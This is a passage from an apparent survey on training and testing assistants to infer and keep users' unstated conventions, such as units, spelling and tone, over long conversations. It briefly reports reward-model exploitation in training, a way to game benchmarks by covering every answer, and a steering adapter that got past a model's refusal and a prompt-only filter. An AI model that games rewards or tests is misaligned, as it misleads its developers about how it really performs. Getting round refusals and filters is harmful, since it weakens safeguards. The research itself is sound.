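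The simple checks that catch a wrong unit, spelling or verb ending in a draft could also supply rewards for training. But a check that only looks for Fahrenheit would pass "bake until just set", which gives no temperature. The check should also require a temperature when the user has asked for one.

Training an assistant's tone usually requires a reward model, which the assistant may learn to exploit. DeepSeek found that long training on such rewards could lead to exploitation, so it used them in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage. When training its reward model, it also matched the lengths of chosen and rejected replies to reduce reward models' known bias towards long answers.

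To make the scoring more careful, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, trained a reward model to write a critique of each step in the assistant's reasoning before scoring it. They used 3,000 invented situations in which a stated preference implies an unstated one. For example, a user who doesn't want to share their live location may also object to a service that keeps a log of their arrivals.

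With the full method, Qwen2.5-7B's score for following preferences on 300 held-out situations rose from 23.0% to 84.7%. Training the same model on good examples without the elaborate reward had already raised the score to 83.3%, so the examples evidently mattered much more than the critiques. In ten-turn conversations, people rated the full method 3.92 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.72 for a model that was only prompted to reason step by step. The preferences were mainly about content, so the effect on tone or layout could differ.

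### Training for more than one turn

A model trained on single replies may follow a convention well at first and then lose it. *DIAL* (2026), published in October, gives a clear example. Its method controls how strongly a model follows an instruction such as "write like Shakespeare". The researchers start with the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the instruction, then combine them:

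p(token) ∝ p(token without instruction)^(1−α) × p(token with instruction)^α

When α is 1, the instruction has its ordinary effect. A smaller α weakens the effect and a larger one exaggerates it. Suppose the model gives "thee" a probability of 1% and "you" 60% without the instruction, and 10% and 40% with it. If α is 2, "thee" becomes 3.75 times as likely as "you".

Calculating this directly means running the model twice for every token. The researchers instead trained a small add-on, called an adapter, to produce nearly the same result in one run. The adapter takes the instruction and the chosen α as input, then adjusts the model's internal state at each token. Its training used 14,880 concept descriptions and needed no human-written example replies.

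The researchers then tested Gemma-2-9B in ten-turn conversations. They compared the adapter with an ordinary instruction in the first message and with DIAL-LoRA, a variant that learned from the same training signal but changes the model's weights. DIAL-LoRA reads the concept and its strength from a line at the start of the first reply. Two other models scored how clearly each reply expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

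| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |
| DIAL-LoRA, with the line given once | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

With no instruction, the score at turn 10 was 0.16, so the two methods that gave the concept only once had lost nearly all their effect by then. DIAL kept more of its effect because its adapter acts on every token, but it also weakened. From turn 2 onward, DIAL scored 0.65 lower on average than when the same requests were sent alone.

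The researchers then put one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests. This tripled the training time, from about 4 to 12 hours on one graphics processor, but largely stopped the decline. An overall score that also covers fluency and how well the reply answers the request stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns. Without the extra turns in training, it had fallen to 0.75 by turn 10.

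The same change didn't help DIAL-LoRA, which scored 0.12 overall at turn 10. Its training probably explains why. The earlier turns in its training conversations were unrelated to the request, so the model saw no examples in which a line in one reply governed a later one. It had learned to follow a line directly before its reply, and after turn 1 there was no such line. Training data therefore needs to include some long conversations in which an early cue determines a later reply.

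DIAL isn't a full solution for unstated conventions either, because somebody has to write the instruction for the adapter. Repeating an instruction in every message worked almost as well in this test, with an overall score of 1.34 at turn 10 and no training. DIAL also suits some conventions better than others. In a separate test on Gemma without the instruction in the prompt, a version of DIAL trained on more kinds of instruction met 85.4% of requirements on capital letters, compared with 71.9% for the ordinary prompt. It met only 12.9% of requirements to answer in a particular language, compared with 93.5% for the ordinary prompt.

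### Learning to form a convention with a partner

Some conventions form only during a conversation. For example, people who talk about the same thing repeatedly usually find shorter ways to refer to it. Language models have tended not to do this, and may give a full description each time, even after a shorter one would be clear.

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used software to find phrases that refer to the same thing in 2,000 television scripts, then made two kinds of preference pair from them. For example, a character might first mention "the old red truck behind the barn" and later say "the truck". In the first kind of pair, the short phrase is chosen at the later mention and the long one is rejected. In the second kind, the choice is reversed at the first mention, because the listener doesn't yet know which truck it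 is. These reversed pairs keep the model from learning to always prefer the shorter phrase. There were 11,106 pairs of the first kind and 10,135 of the second.

Pairs that differ by only a few words cause a problem for DPO, because its loss depends on the gap between the replies. In the earlier example, a was 5 and b was −5. If both fell, to −5 and −15, the gap and the loss would be the same, but the chosen reply would have become less likely. Hua and colleagues therefore used another loss:

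loss = −σ(β × a) + σ(β × b)

This loss separately encourages a higher probability for the chosen reply and a lower one for the rejected reply. Pairs that differ only in "colour" and "color" could cause the same problem, so the loss may also suit spelling. Hua and colleagues also taught the model to write a special marker before mentioning something again, which helped it distinguish later mentions from first ones.

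The test was a guessing game that wasn't in the training data. A model described one of four household objects without naming it, and GPT-4o-mini guessed which one it meant. Each object came up six times. The trained Gemma 2 9B shortened its descriptions by 26%, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B by 14%. GPT-4o-mini's guesses also became more accurate. Untrained models often wrote longer descriptions as the game went on.

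People still did better, ending at 17.3 characters. That figure leaves out about a third of the participants, who seem to have thought they had to change their wording each time. The training barely affected the models' general ability, with scores on a broad test changing by +0.2 and −0.8 points.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained models without examples of people shortening their descriptions. They had two models play a similar game with pictures. At each turn, the speaker wrote four descriptions of the target, and the listener guessed from each one. The shortest description that led to a correct guess became the chosen reply, and the others became rejected replies.

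The models could see earlier turns, so a short phrase could succeed once the listener had seen a fuller version. When people played as listeners with photographs, the trained speaker used 41% fewer words by the end of the game, and the listeners' success rose by about 16%. Both parts of the rule were necessary. Training only for correct guesses made messages 7% longer over the game, while training only for brevity made them harder to understand.

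This training could help an assistant stop explaining "twaróg, a Polish curd cheese" in every reply to a cook who used the word first. But people don't always keep to the shortest description that works. Speakers in Brennan and Clark's study often went on saying "loafer" when "shoe" would have been enough, and a reward for brevity would have favoured "shoe". Training may need a separate penalty for unnecessary changes of wording.

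### Building examples by deleting the instruction

Training on units, spelling or tone requires conversations in which the right convention is known but the user hasn't stated it. A developer could make them by writing a conversation with a full specification, then deleting the specification and leaving the cues. The steps might be:

1. Write a conversation that includes both the cues and a statement such as "I use Celsius, British spelling and short answers".
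2. Have a model reply while it can still see the statement, and check the reply.
3. Delete the statement, but keep the user's 180 °C, her "colour" and the short replies that she accepted.
4. Train the model to give the same reply to the shortened conversation.

Oh and colleagues used a small version of this idea when they told OLMo the right language and then removed the instruction. The method works because models are usually much better at following a stated convention than at inferring one. Stating the convention produces the right answer for training, and deleting the statement makes the model rely on other evidence.

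A reward for these examples could be:

reward = correct answer (0 or 1) × conventions followed / conventions checked

If a correct reply to "and the oven?" is short and in English but uses Fahrenheit, it follows two of three conventions and scores 0.67. The score is multiplied by correctness, so a reply with the wrong temperature scores zero even if it is in perfect British English.

The deletion must leave enough evidence to infer the convention. If nothing left in the conversation suggests Celsius, the model learns to default to Celsius for everyone. Developers could show the shortened conversations to several people and keep those where most agree on the convention, as Oh and colleagues did for their benchmark. The other conversations could help train the model to ask a question or state an assumption.

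The examples also need matched versions, so that a fixed habit can't succeed:

| Evidence left in the conversation | Reply to reward |
|---|---|
| She baked at 180 °C, then pasted an American recipe in °F | Celsius |
| She baked at 350°F, then pasted a Polish recipe in °C | Fahrenheit |
| She baked at 180 °C, but is now using her cousin's American oven | Fahrenheit |
| She has mentioned no temperature or place | Both units |

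A model that always uses Celsius alone would pass only one of the four versions, and one that copies the latest figure would fail the first two. The number of unrelated turns between the cue and the question should also vary, because DIAL-LoRA shows what can happen when the training data contains no early cue that matters later.

Real conversations could supply some examples. If an assistant answers in Fahrenheit and the user writes "in Celsius please", the corrected answer can become the chosen reply and the original the rejected reply. The developer deletes the user's correction, but should use the example only if an earlier message already pointed to Celsius. Users correct only the mistakes they notice, so this source would contain many examples of wrong languages and units but few of wrong spellings.

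The full procedure is a proposal, and no one has tested whether it helps with units, spelling or register. Invented conversations may also make the cues too obvious. A real user may give one weak cue in ten turns, but a model asked to write as a British user might put "colour", "kettle" and "fortnight" in one message.

### Side effects

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) found that after safety training on English examples alone, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model replied in the user's language nearly 40% less often when that language was German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian. The same training had almost no effect on how often a 70-billion-parameter Llama model replied in the user's language.

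Training in one other language can go wrong in a similar way. *GRPO Beyond English* trained some models on prompts in a single language and rewarded them for reasoning in that language. When these models received prompts in other languages, they reasoned in the training language 51.0% of the time and in the language of the prompt only 35.0%. For a model trained only on Telugu prompts, following "reason in Telugu" or "reason in the user's language" would earn the same reward, so the model would have no way to tell which rule the developers meant. Models trained on several languages consistently reasoned in the language of the prompt, even when it wasn't one of their training languages.

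A model could learn the same kind of shortcut for any convention. If every British user in the training data writes "colour", the model may learn to look for that word and miss a user who writes "organise" or "tyre". If the user's own temperature always comes before the recipe's, the model may learn to copy the first number in the conversation. Developers can detect such shortcuts by changing the cue's wording and position in the test examples while keeping the correct reply the same.

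Training can also make a model too rigid. If the convention never changes within the training examples, the model may learn to keep the first one it infers, and continue using Celsius after the cook has moved to Chicago. Hua and colleagues mention a related case, where a speaker needs to return to a fuller description because the listener is confused. A model with a strong habit of shortening descriptions might not do so.

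An adapter such as DIAL makes this problem worse because it applies its instruction at every token until the software changes it. If the cook says "you can be chattier than this", an adapter set for short replies will keep working against her request. Strong settings can also override a model's other training. When the prompt asked Phi-4 for an evil persona, it refused and scored 0 out of 100 for expressing one, but it scored 24.4 when the adapter supplied the instruction at α = 2. A filter that checks only the prompt would miss that instruction, so developers also need to check the adapter's settings and the model's replies.

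## Measuring whether conventions are inferred and kept

To test whether an assistant follows a convention the user never stated, graders need other evidence of what the user wanted. Without it, they can't mark a reply in Celsius, for example, as right or wrong.

### Where the right answer comes from

One option is to ask people who resemble the user, as OLA and CAPRI did. This works when those people agree. In the tests of Korean car assistants, annotators agreed well about speech levels but poorly about conciseness, so their judgments can settle only questions about speech levels. A benchmark should also report how often people choose the expected convention. If they do so 91% of the time, a model that scores 88% is close to the human level.

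National standards take less work to apply, because a researcher who knows the user's country can mark thousands of replies without annotators. But they describe a country's conventions, which may differ from an individual user's. An answer key for Poland would wrongly penalise "colour" in a reply to the cook, and one for Britain would not cover "twaróg".

Researchers can also write a profile of an invented user's preferences, hide it from the assistant, and use it as the answer key. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for travel planning, with 82 preferences that a simulated user only hints at. A user who wants direct flights, for example, mentions a tight schedule and a wish to spend little time in transit. The answer key is exact, but the researchers wrote every hint to be unambiguous, and real users' hints are often vaguer. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) uses hidden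 profiles to test asking instead of inference, because its simulated user never volunteers a preference.

Scores also depend on how many answers a benchmark accepts. On UserBench, GPT-4o scored 0.33 out of 1 when it could choose only one option for each part of a trip. When it could offer several, it scored 0.71 but uncovered fewer of the user's preferences (15%, compared with 27%). A model can score well on a benchmark that accepts several answers by covering every possibility, much as an assistant could pass a test of whether it uses a user's preferred units by always giving both metric and imperial.

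Follow-up messages from real users are the most natural evidence of unstated expectations. Someone who replies "shorter, please" evidently wanted a shorter answer. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExpectBench, a benchmark built by searching 4.8 million chatbot conversations. It contains 12,000 requests and the 34,876 expectations that users revealed afterwards. The best of six models, GPT-4o, scored 2.72 out of 5 for meeting these expectations. When the models predicted up to ten expectations from the request alone, the best covered only about 40% of those users had revealed, although users had revealed fewer than three per request on average. Expectations about organisation and presentation were easier to predict than practical ones.

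Those scores are low partly because the benchmark includes an expectation only if a user raised it after an earlier reply had missed it. It therefore leaves out conventions that the chatbot got right. Some users may also have formed the expectation only after reading the reply.

Counting explicit corrections also misses many errors. *UXBench Pro* (2026) collects conversations with signs of dissatisfaction, and only 11.5% of them contain an explicit complaint. In 39.7%, the user tries to get the conversation back on track. Verbosity, misread intent and incomplete work make up 63.8% of the failures, while factual errors make up 6.8%.

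Different conventions need different answer keys. For currency or the order of dates, a national standard is usually enough once a cue shows which country's conventions apply. For tone and length, it is better to use several people's judgments of the same conversation, and the benchmark should accept more than one kind of reply where they disagree.

### Building the test

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can pick up Celsius from a passing remark and keep using it. A suitable test would have these steps:

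1. Write two conversations that differ in one cue. In one, the user's last cake cracked at 180 °C, and in the other, at 350°F.
2. Remove the cue and run the conversation again to find the model's default.
3. State the convention just before the question ("I use Celsius"). This is the oracle condition.
4. Put unrelated turns between the cue and the question, for example 10 in one version and 40 in another.
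5. End with a late probe, which is a question that depends on the convention without mentioning it, such as "and the oven?"
6. Repeat each run several times, with the cue in different words and places.

For *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) built Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns in a similar way. In one, a user remarks that the couch is covered in cat hair and, dozens of turns later, asks for ten flowers that are easy to keep at home. A good answer leaves out lilies and other flowers that are toxic to cats. The researchers fixed the right answer and the scoring before adding the unrelated turns, then checked that the new turns neither changed the answer nor gave it away. In the test of Celsius, this check would remove a distracting turn in which the user mentions moving to Florida.

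Rewording an instruction can also affect scores. Laban and colleagues split instructions into reworded pieces and sent them to the model one at a time. To check the effect of the rewording, they also ran a test with all the pieces in one message. If a model passed that test but failed when the pieces arrived separately, the rewording had not caused the failure.

The researcher also has to decide whether the earlier replies in the transcript are prewritten or come from the model being tested. Prewritten replies give every model the same conversation. The model's own replies are closer to real use, but one mistake can influence the next. In a side experiment, Ye and colleagues found that including the assistant's replies helped models retain casual early facts, while leaving the replies out reduced errors about values the user had revised.

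#### Locating the fault

The runs are most useful in combination. The table gives invented scores for three models whose default is the wrong convention for this user.

| Run | Weak inference | Weak execution | Weak persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Cue just before the question | 30% | 55% | 95% |
| Convention stated just before the question | 98% | 58% | 98% |
| Cue, then 40 unrelated turns | 28% | 53% | 40% |

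A simple way to compare them is to calculate how much of the possible improvement the cue produces:

effect of the cue = (score with cue − score with no cue) / (score when told − score with no cue)

For the model with weak inference, this figure is 20/88, or 23%. It can follow the convention but rarely infers it. For the model with weak execution, the figure is 45/48, or 94%. It makes nearly full use of the cue but often fails to follow the convention even when it is stated, as models did with terse replies. The third model's figure falls from 97% to 34% after 40 turns, so it infers the convention and then loses it. Another run, with the convention stated 40 turns before the question, would show whether this model loses stated conventions just as easily.

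As with matched training examples, the 350°F conversation catches a model that simply uses Celsius every time.

Relying only on a late probe can be misleading. In one of the cat conversations, Grok 4.5 took account of the cat and recognised that lilies are toxic, but still recommended other flowers that are toxic to cats. If only the final answer had been scored, the model would have seemed to have forgotten the cat.

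### What to count

The simplest measure is the pass rate per reply:

pass rate = replies that follow the convention / replies in which it could apply

Many replies about a cheesecake contain no temperature. Counting them as passes would make almost any model look reliable about Celsius.

*Survival to turn n* is the share of conversations that reach that turn without a slip. If slips are independent, then at the 98% pass rate used earlier, about 67% of conversations survive to turn 20 and 36% to turn 50.

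However, slips are not independent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors when their earlier errors were still in the transcript. Showing them only the latest turns helped, but asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that when researchers planted random wrong answers in a conversation, more than 75% of the models' wrong choices repeated a planted answer. Reasoning before answering may prevent this, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites an experiment on simple calculations in which reasoning removed the effect of earlier errors. None of these tasks involved conventions, but the results support the earlier concern that one slip into Fahrenheit can lead to another.

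When slips cluster, the same pass rate can go with a very different survival rate. Suppose a model returns to Celsius after only 10% of its wrong replies. For 2% of its replies to be wrong overall, it must slip after about 0.2% of its correct ones. Survival to turn 20 is then

0.98 × 0.998¹⁹ ≈ 0.94

Far more conversations have no slips than would if slips occurred independently, but each slip lasts ten replies on average. A user might prefer the model whose slips are scattered.

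The chance of a slip can also change during a conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) gave models a single instruction at the start of 50-turn conversations, and average accuracy fell by 26% from the first turn to the last. Calculating survival from a pass rate assumes that the chance is constant, so researchers should measure survival from whole conversations instead. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests the misuse of memories, reports both the failures in the final reply and the share of conversations with at least one failure.

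*Recovery* is the share of slips that the model corrects at the next opportunity. It needs separate figures for slips the user pointed out and slips the user ignored, because obeying a correction is much easier than noticing a mistake. *One Battle After Another* (2025) includes recovery among its scores, and its conversations continue until the simulated user runs out of patience.

A model could do well on all these measures by never changing its behaviour. The test therefore needs conversations in which the convention really changes, such as the cook's move to Chicago, and a count of the times the model wrongly resists:

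false alarm rate = replies that keep the old convention after a real change / all relevant replies after a real change

For quotations and one-off exceptions, tests need to count instead how often the model drops a convention it should have kept. Models seem to handle explicit changes fairly easily at first. When the user in SEQUOR replaced one instruction with another, accuracy returned to about its original level, but it then often fell faster than before. Repeated revisions are harder for some models. On Hy-MultiTurn's tasks with changing values, Grok 4.5 scored 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 53.8%. In one case, Gemini gave a price that the user had already replaced.

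Asking questions can prevent errors, so a fair comparison also has to include the number of questions:

questions per error avoided = questions asked / (errors without asking − errors with asking)

Suppose an assistant makes 20 errors in 100 conversations if it never asks, and 8 if it asks 30 questions. It has then asked 2.5 questions for each error avoided. The oven example assigned a penalty of 0.3 to each question and 1 to a wrong unit, so the questions add up to a penalty of 0.75 per error avoided, which is less than the penalty for the error. If the assistant had asked all 100 users and prevented only 10 errors, the penalty would have been 3 per error avoided.

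This ratio doesn't show which questions were unnecessary. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) labels 1,661 points in 423 conversations by whether the user has said enough for an answer. In some conversations the user says enough early on, so a model can't pass simply by waiting for the end. Eight people checked the first version and found that some labels wrongly required details that only confirmed a default. A test of conventions could easily have the same flaw, rewarding a model for asking whether to use Celsius when it would have used Celsius anyway.

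### What current benchmarks test

Most tests of long conversations are about things the user has said. *When Instructions Change* (2026) lists their subjects, including how quickly compliance decays, whether models retain instructions and system messages, and how they handle constraints that users add or replace.

SEQUOR shows why instruction-following tests are hard to adapt to unstated conventions. Its 1,446 instructions come from real conversations and concern form, style or structure. Canaverde and colleagues removed instructions that models usually followed without being told, along with those that judges couldn't mark consistently. That makes sense for testing whether models follow instructions, but a test of unstated conventions needs some of the removed cases. It has to show whether a model that follows a convention unprompted is responding to a cue or using its default.

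Other benchmarks test requirements that users leave unstated, but these seldom concern the form of the reply. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) gave agents simple requests with hidden requirements, such as respecting someone's privacy, that the agents could discover by exploring a simulated environment. MultiChallenge, described in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), has 273 conversations, of which 113 test memory for earlier information and 69 test whether the model retains an instruction. The conversations average only five turns. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) is a spoken counterpart. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, mentions TRUEBench, which tests office assistants on implicit and explicit constraints in several languages.

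| Benchmark | What the user leaves unstated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SEQUOR | Nothing | Best model above 70% throughout 50 turns of changing instructions |
| Hy-MultiTurn | In one of six parts, that an early remark matters later | Best model fully correct in 41.1% of replies |
| Audio MultiChallenge | In one part, that earlier information matters later | Leading models averaged 21.6% on that part |
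| UserBench | Travel preferences, which the user hints at | Best model 0.33 out of 1 |
| Implicit Intelligence | Requirements the agent can discover | Best model passed 48.3% of scenarios |
| ExpectBench | Expectations revealed in later messages | Best model 2.72 out of 5 |

None of the benchmarks in the table tests whether a model infers a unit, spelling or form of address and keeps it through a long conversation. OLA and CAPRI test whether a model infers language and units in short exchanges, and MemPABench tests an assistant's manners over many sessions.

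Hy-MultiTurn's cat conversation comes closest to measuring whether models infer and keep unstated conventions. On tasks of that kind, GPT-5.5 scored 71.2% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 19.2%. Turning on reasoning raised overall scores by 7 to 14 percentage points in the five model families where the researchers could compare scores with and without it. The researchers chose the 209 tasks from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so the scores overstate how often models fail in ordinary conversation. Newer models have since appeared, so the results are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of how well today's assistants do.

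### Checks that a program can run

A language identifier works well on a paragraph but poorly on a fragment. "160 °C" is the same in English and Polish, and the identifier may mistake a short English sentence containing "twaróg" and "sernik" for Polish. The Language Confusion Benchmark leaves out very short lines for this reason, but the cook's ideal replies are very short. A test should report how many replies it couldn't classify and list the foreign words each reply may keep.

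Setting a minimum confidence doesn't solve this. Canaverde and colleagues discarded any instruction that their language identifier scored below 0.65 for English. That rule is reasonable for collecting data, but when scoring replies it could discard the mixed-language ones, which are the most worth examining.

A program that checks units by searching for "°F" will miss "set the oven to 325", and it needs a rule for answers that give both units, such as "160 °C (320 °F)". To test the program that marked one part of Hy-MultiTurn, Ye and colleagues ran it on perfect answers and on answers with deliberate mistakes, then looked for good answers that it had rejected. A checker for units or spelling needs the same tests before anyone relies on its scores.

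### Judges that are also models

Researchers use a language model to judge tone, length and most other conventions. Canaverde and colleagues tested their judge, gpt-oss-120b, on replies that other models had written either to follow or to break an instruction. It failed 11.5% of the replies meant to follow the instruction and passed only 0.7% of those meant to break it. Some of the replies in that 11.5% may really have been faulty, since the researchers inspected only a sample.

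Even so, errors of this size would ruin a measure of survival. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 98%, and the judge passes 88.3% of good replies and 0.7% of bad ones. The measured pass rate is

0.98 × 0.883 + 0.02 × 0.007 ≈ 0.865

If the judge passes 86.5% of replies and its errors are independent, only about 6% of conversations (0.865²⁰) will appear to keep the convention for 20 turns, when the true figure could be 67%. A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can correct the average pass rate but can't tell which conversations had no violations. A second judge or a person should therefore check every reply the first judge fails.

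Using several judges also shows how much the results depend on the choice of judge. Ye and colleagues used judge models from three companies, and the judges agreed on 94.1% of individual decisions. One judge was 3 to 4 points more lenient than the others, but the ranking of the tested models hardly changed.

#### How context changes a verdict

A judge that isn't told what the user wants has to make assumptions. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, measured how much these assumptions matter. They examined 3,580 requests from five collections that researchers use to evaluate models, and kept the 1,881 that three models all classified as needing more context. They generated this context as questions and answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has high blood pressure.

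Judges compared pairs of replies in three conditions. The table shows how often GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each won against the other. The remaining comparisons between them were ties.

| Who saw the context | Model judges: GPT-4o / Gemini | People: GPT-4o / Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 39% / 53% | 40% / 49% |
| Only the judges | 54% / 46% | 41% / 51% |
| The judges and the competing models | 68% / 32% | 53% / 33% |

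Neither competing model saw the context in the first two conditions, yet the model judges changed their preferred winner. People's verdicts barely changed until the replies themselves took the context into account. The reversal in people's verdicts therefore probably reflects how well GPT-4o used the context more than how people judge. The human figures also come from at most 100 requests per condition.

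Context made judges agree more often, by about 3 to 11 percentage points for model judges and 3 to 9 for human judges, although only one of the six increases among human judges was statistically significant. Judges also gave fewer reasons based on style, length or formatting. That is usually an improvement, but in a test of conventions, the judge may need to assess style and length.

Model judges may also be biased towards a particular locale. One in the same study rated GPT-4o's default replies as best suited to Western, well-off, young or middle-aged users. Its ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's, at 0.28 for economic background and 0.53 for culture, so the judge may share some of the bias it was measuring. Language models also assign a higher probability to American spelling than to British, so a judge choosing the better of two replies could favour American spelling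 without giving it as a reason.

It is safer to give the judge the answer key and a narrow question, such as "This user writes British English. Is the reply in British English?" The researcher can then test the judge on matched British and American replies, each with the correct answer key. If the judge makes more mistakes on the British replies, its scores will understate how well models serve British users.

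### Simulated users

Long conversations with real people are slow and expensive to collect, so another model usually plays the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators tended to give all the information at once and complain less.

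Simulated users also leave out many of the cues that a test of conventions depends on. People sent short messages in 29.0% of turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 49.0%. In *TRACER* (2026), the most common sign that gave away simulated users based on Gemini and Doubao was a lack of typing errors, fillers and other human imperfections. A simulated cook would probably write "What temperature should I set the oven to, please?" instead of "and the oven?", which removes the evidence that she wants a brief, informal answer.

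Simulators resemble some users more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant's success with simulated users and with people at each level of difficulty. Among adults under 35, the average gap between the two was 13.0 percentage points for white American speakers of standard American English, and 18.9 each for Indian participants and speakers of African American English. Simulators are therefore least reliable for some of the users whose conventions are most likely to differ from a model's defaults. Results also depend on which model simulates the user. On the full set of shop tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with one version of Claude Sonnet as the user and 75.9% with another.

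Prompting doesn't easily fix this. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people had behaved, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, having people complete a smaller set of the same tasks, and reporting whether the ranking of assistants stays the same. To study conventions, a researcher could also use real users' messages, with their consent, for the turns that contain the cues, and simulate only the distracting turns.
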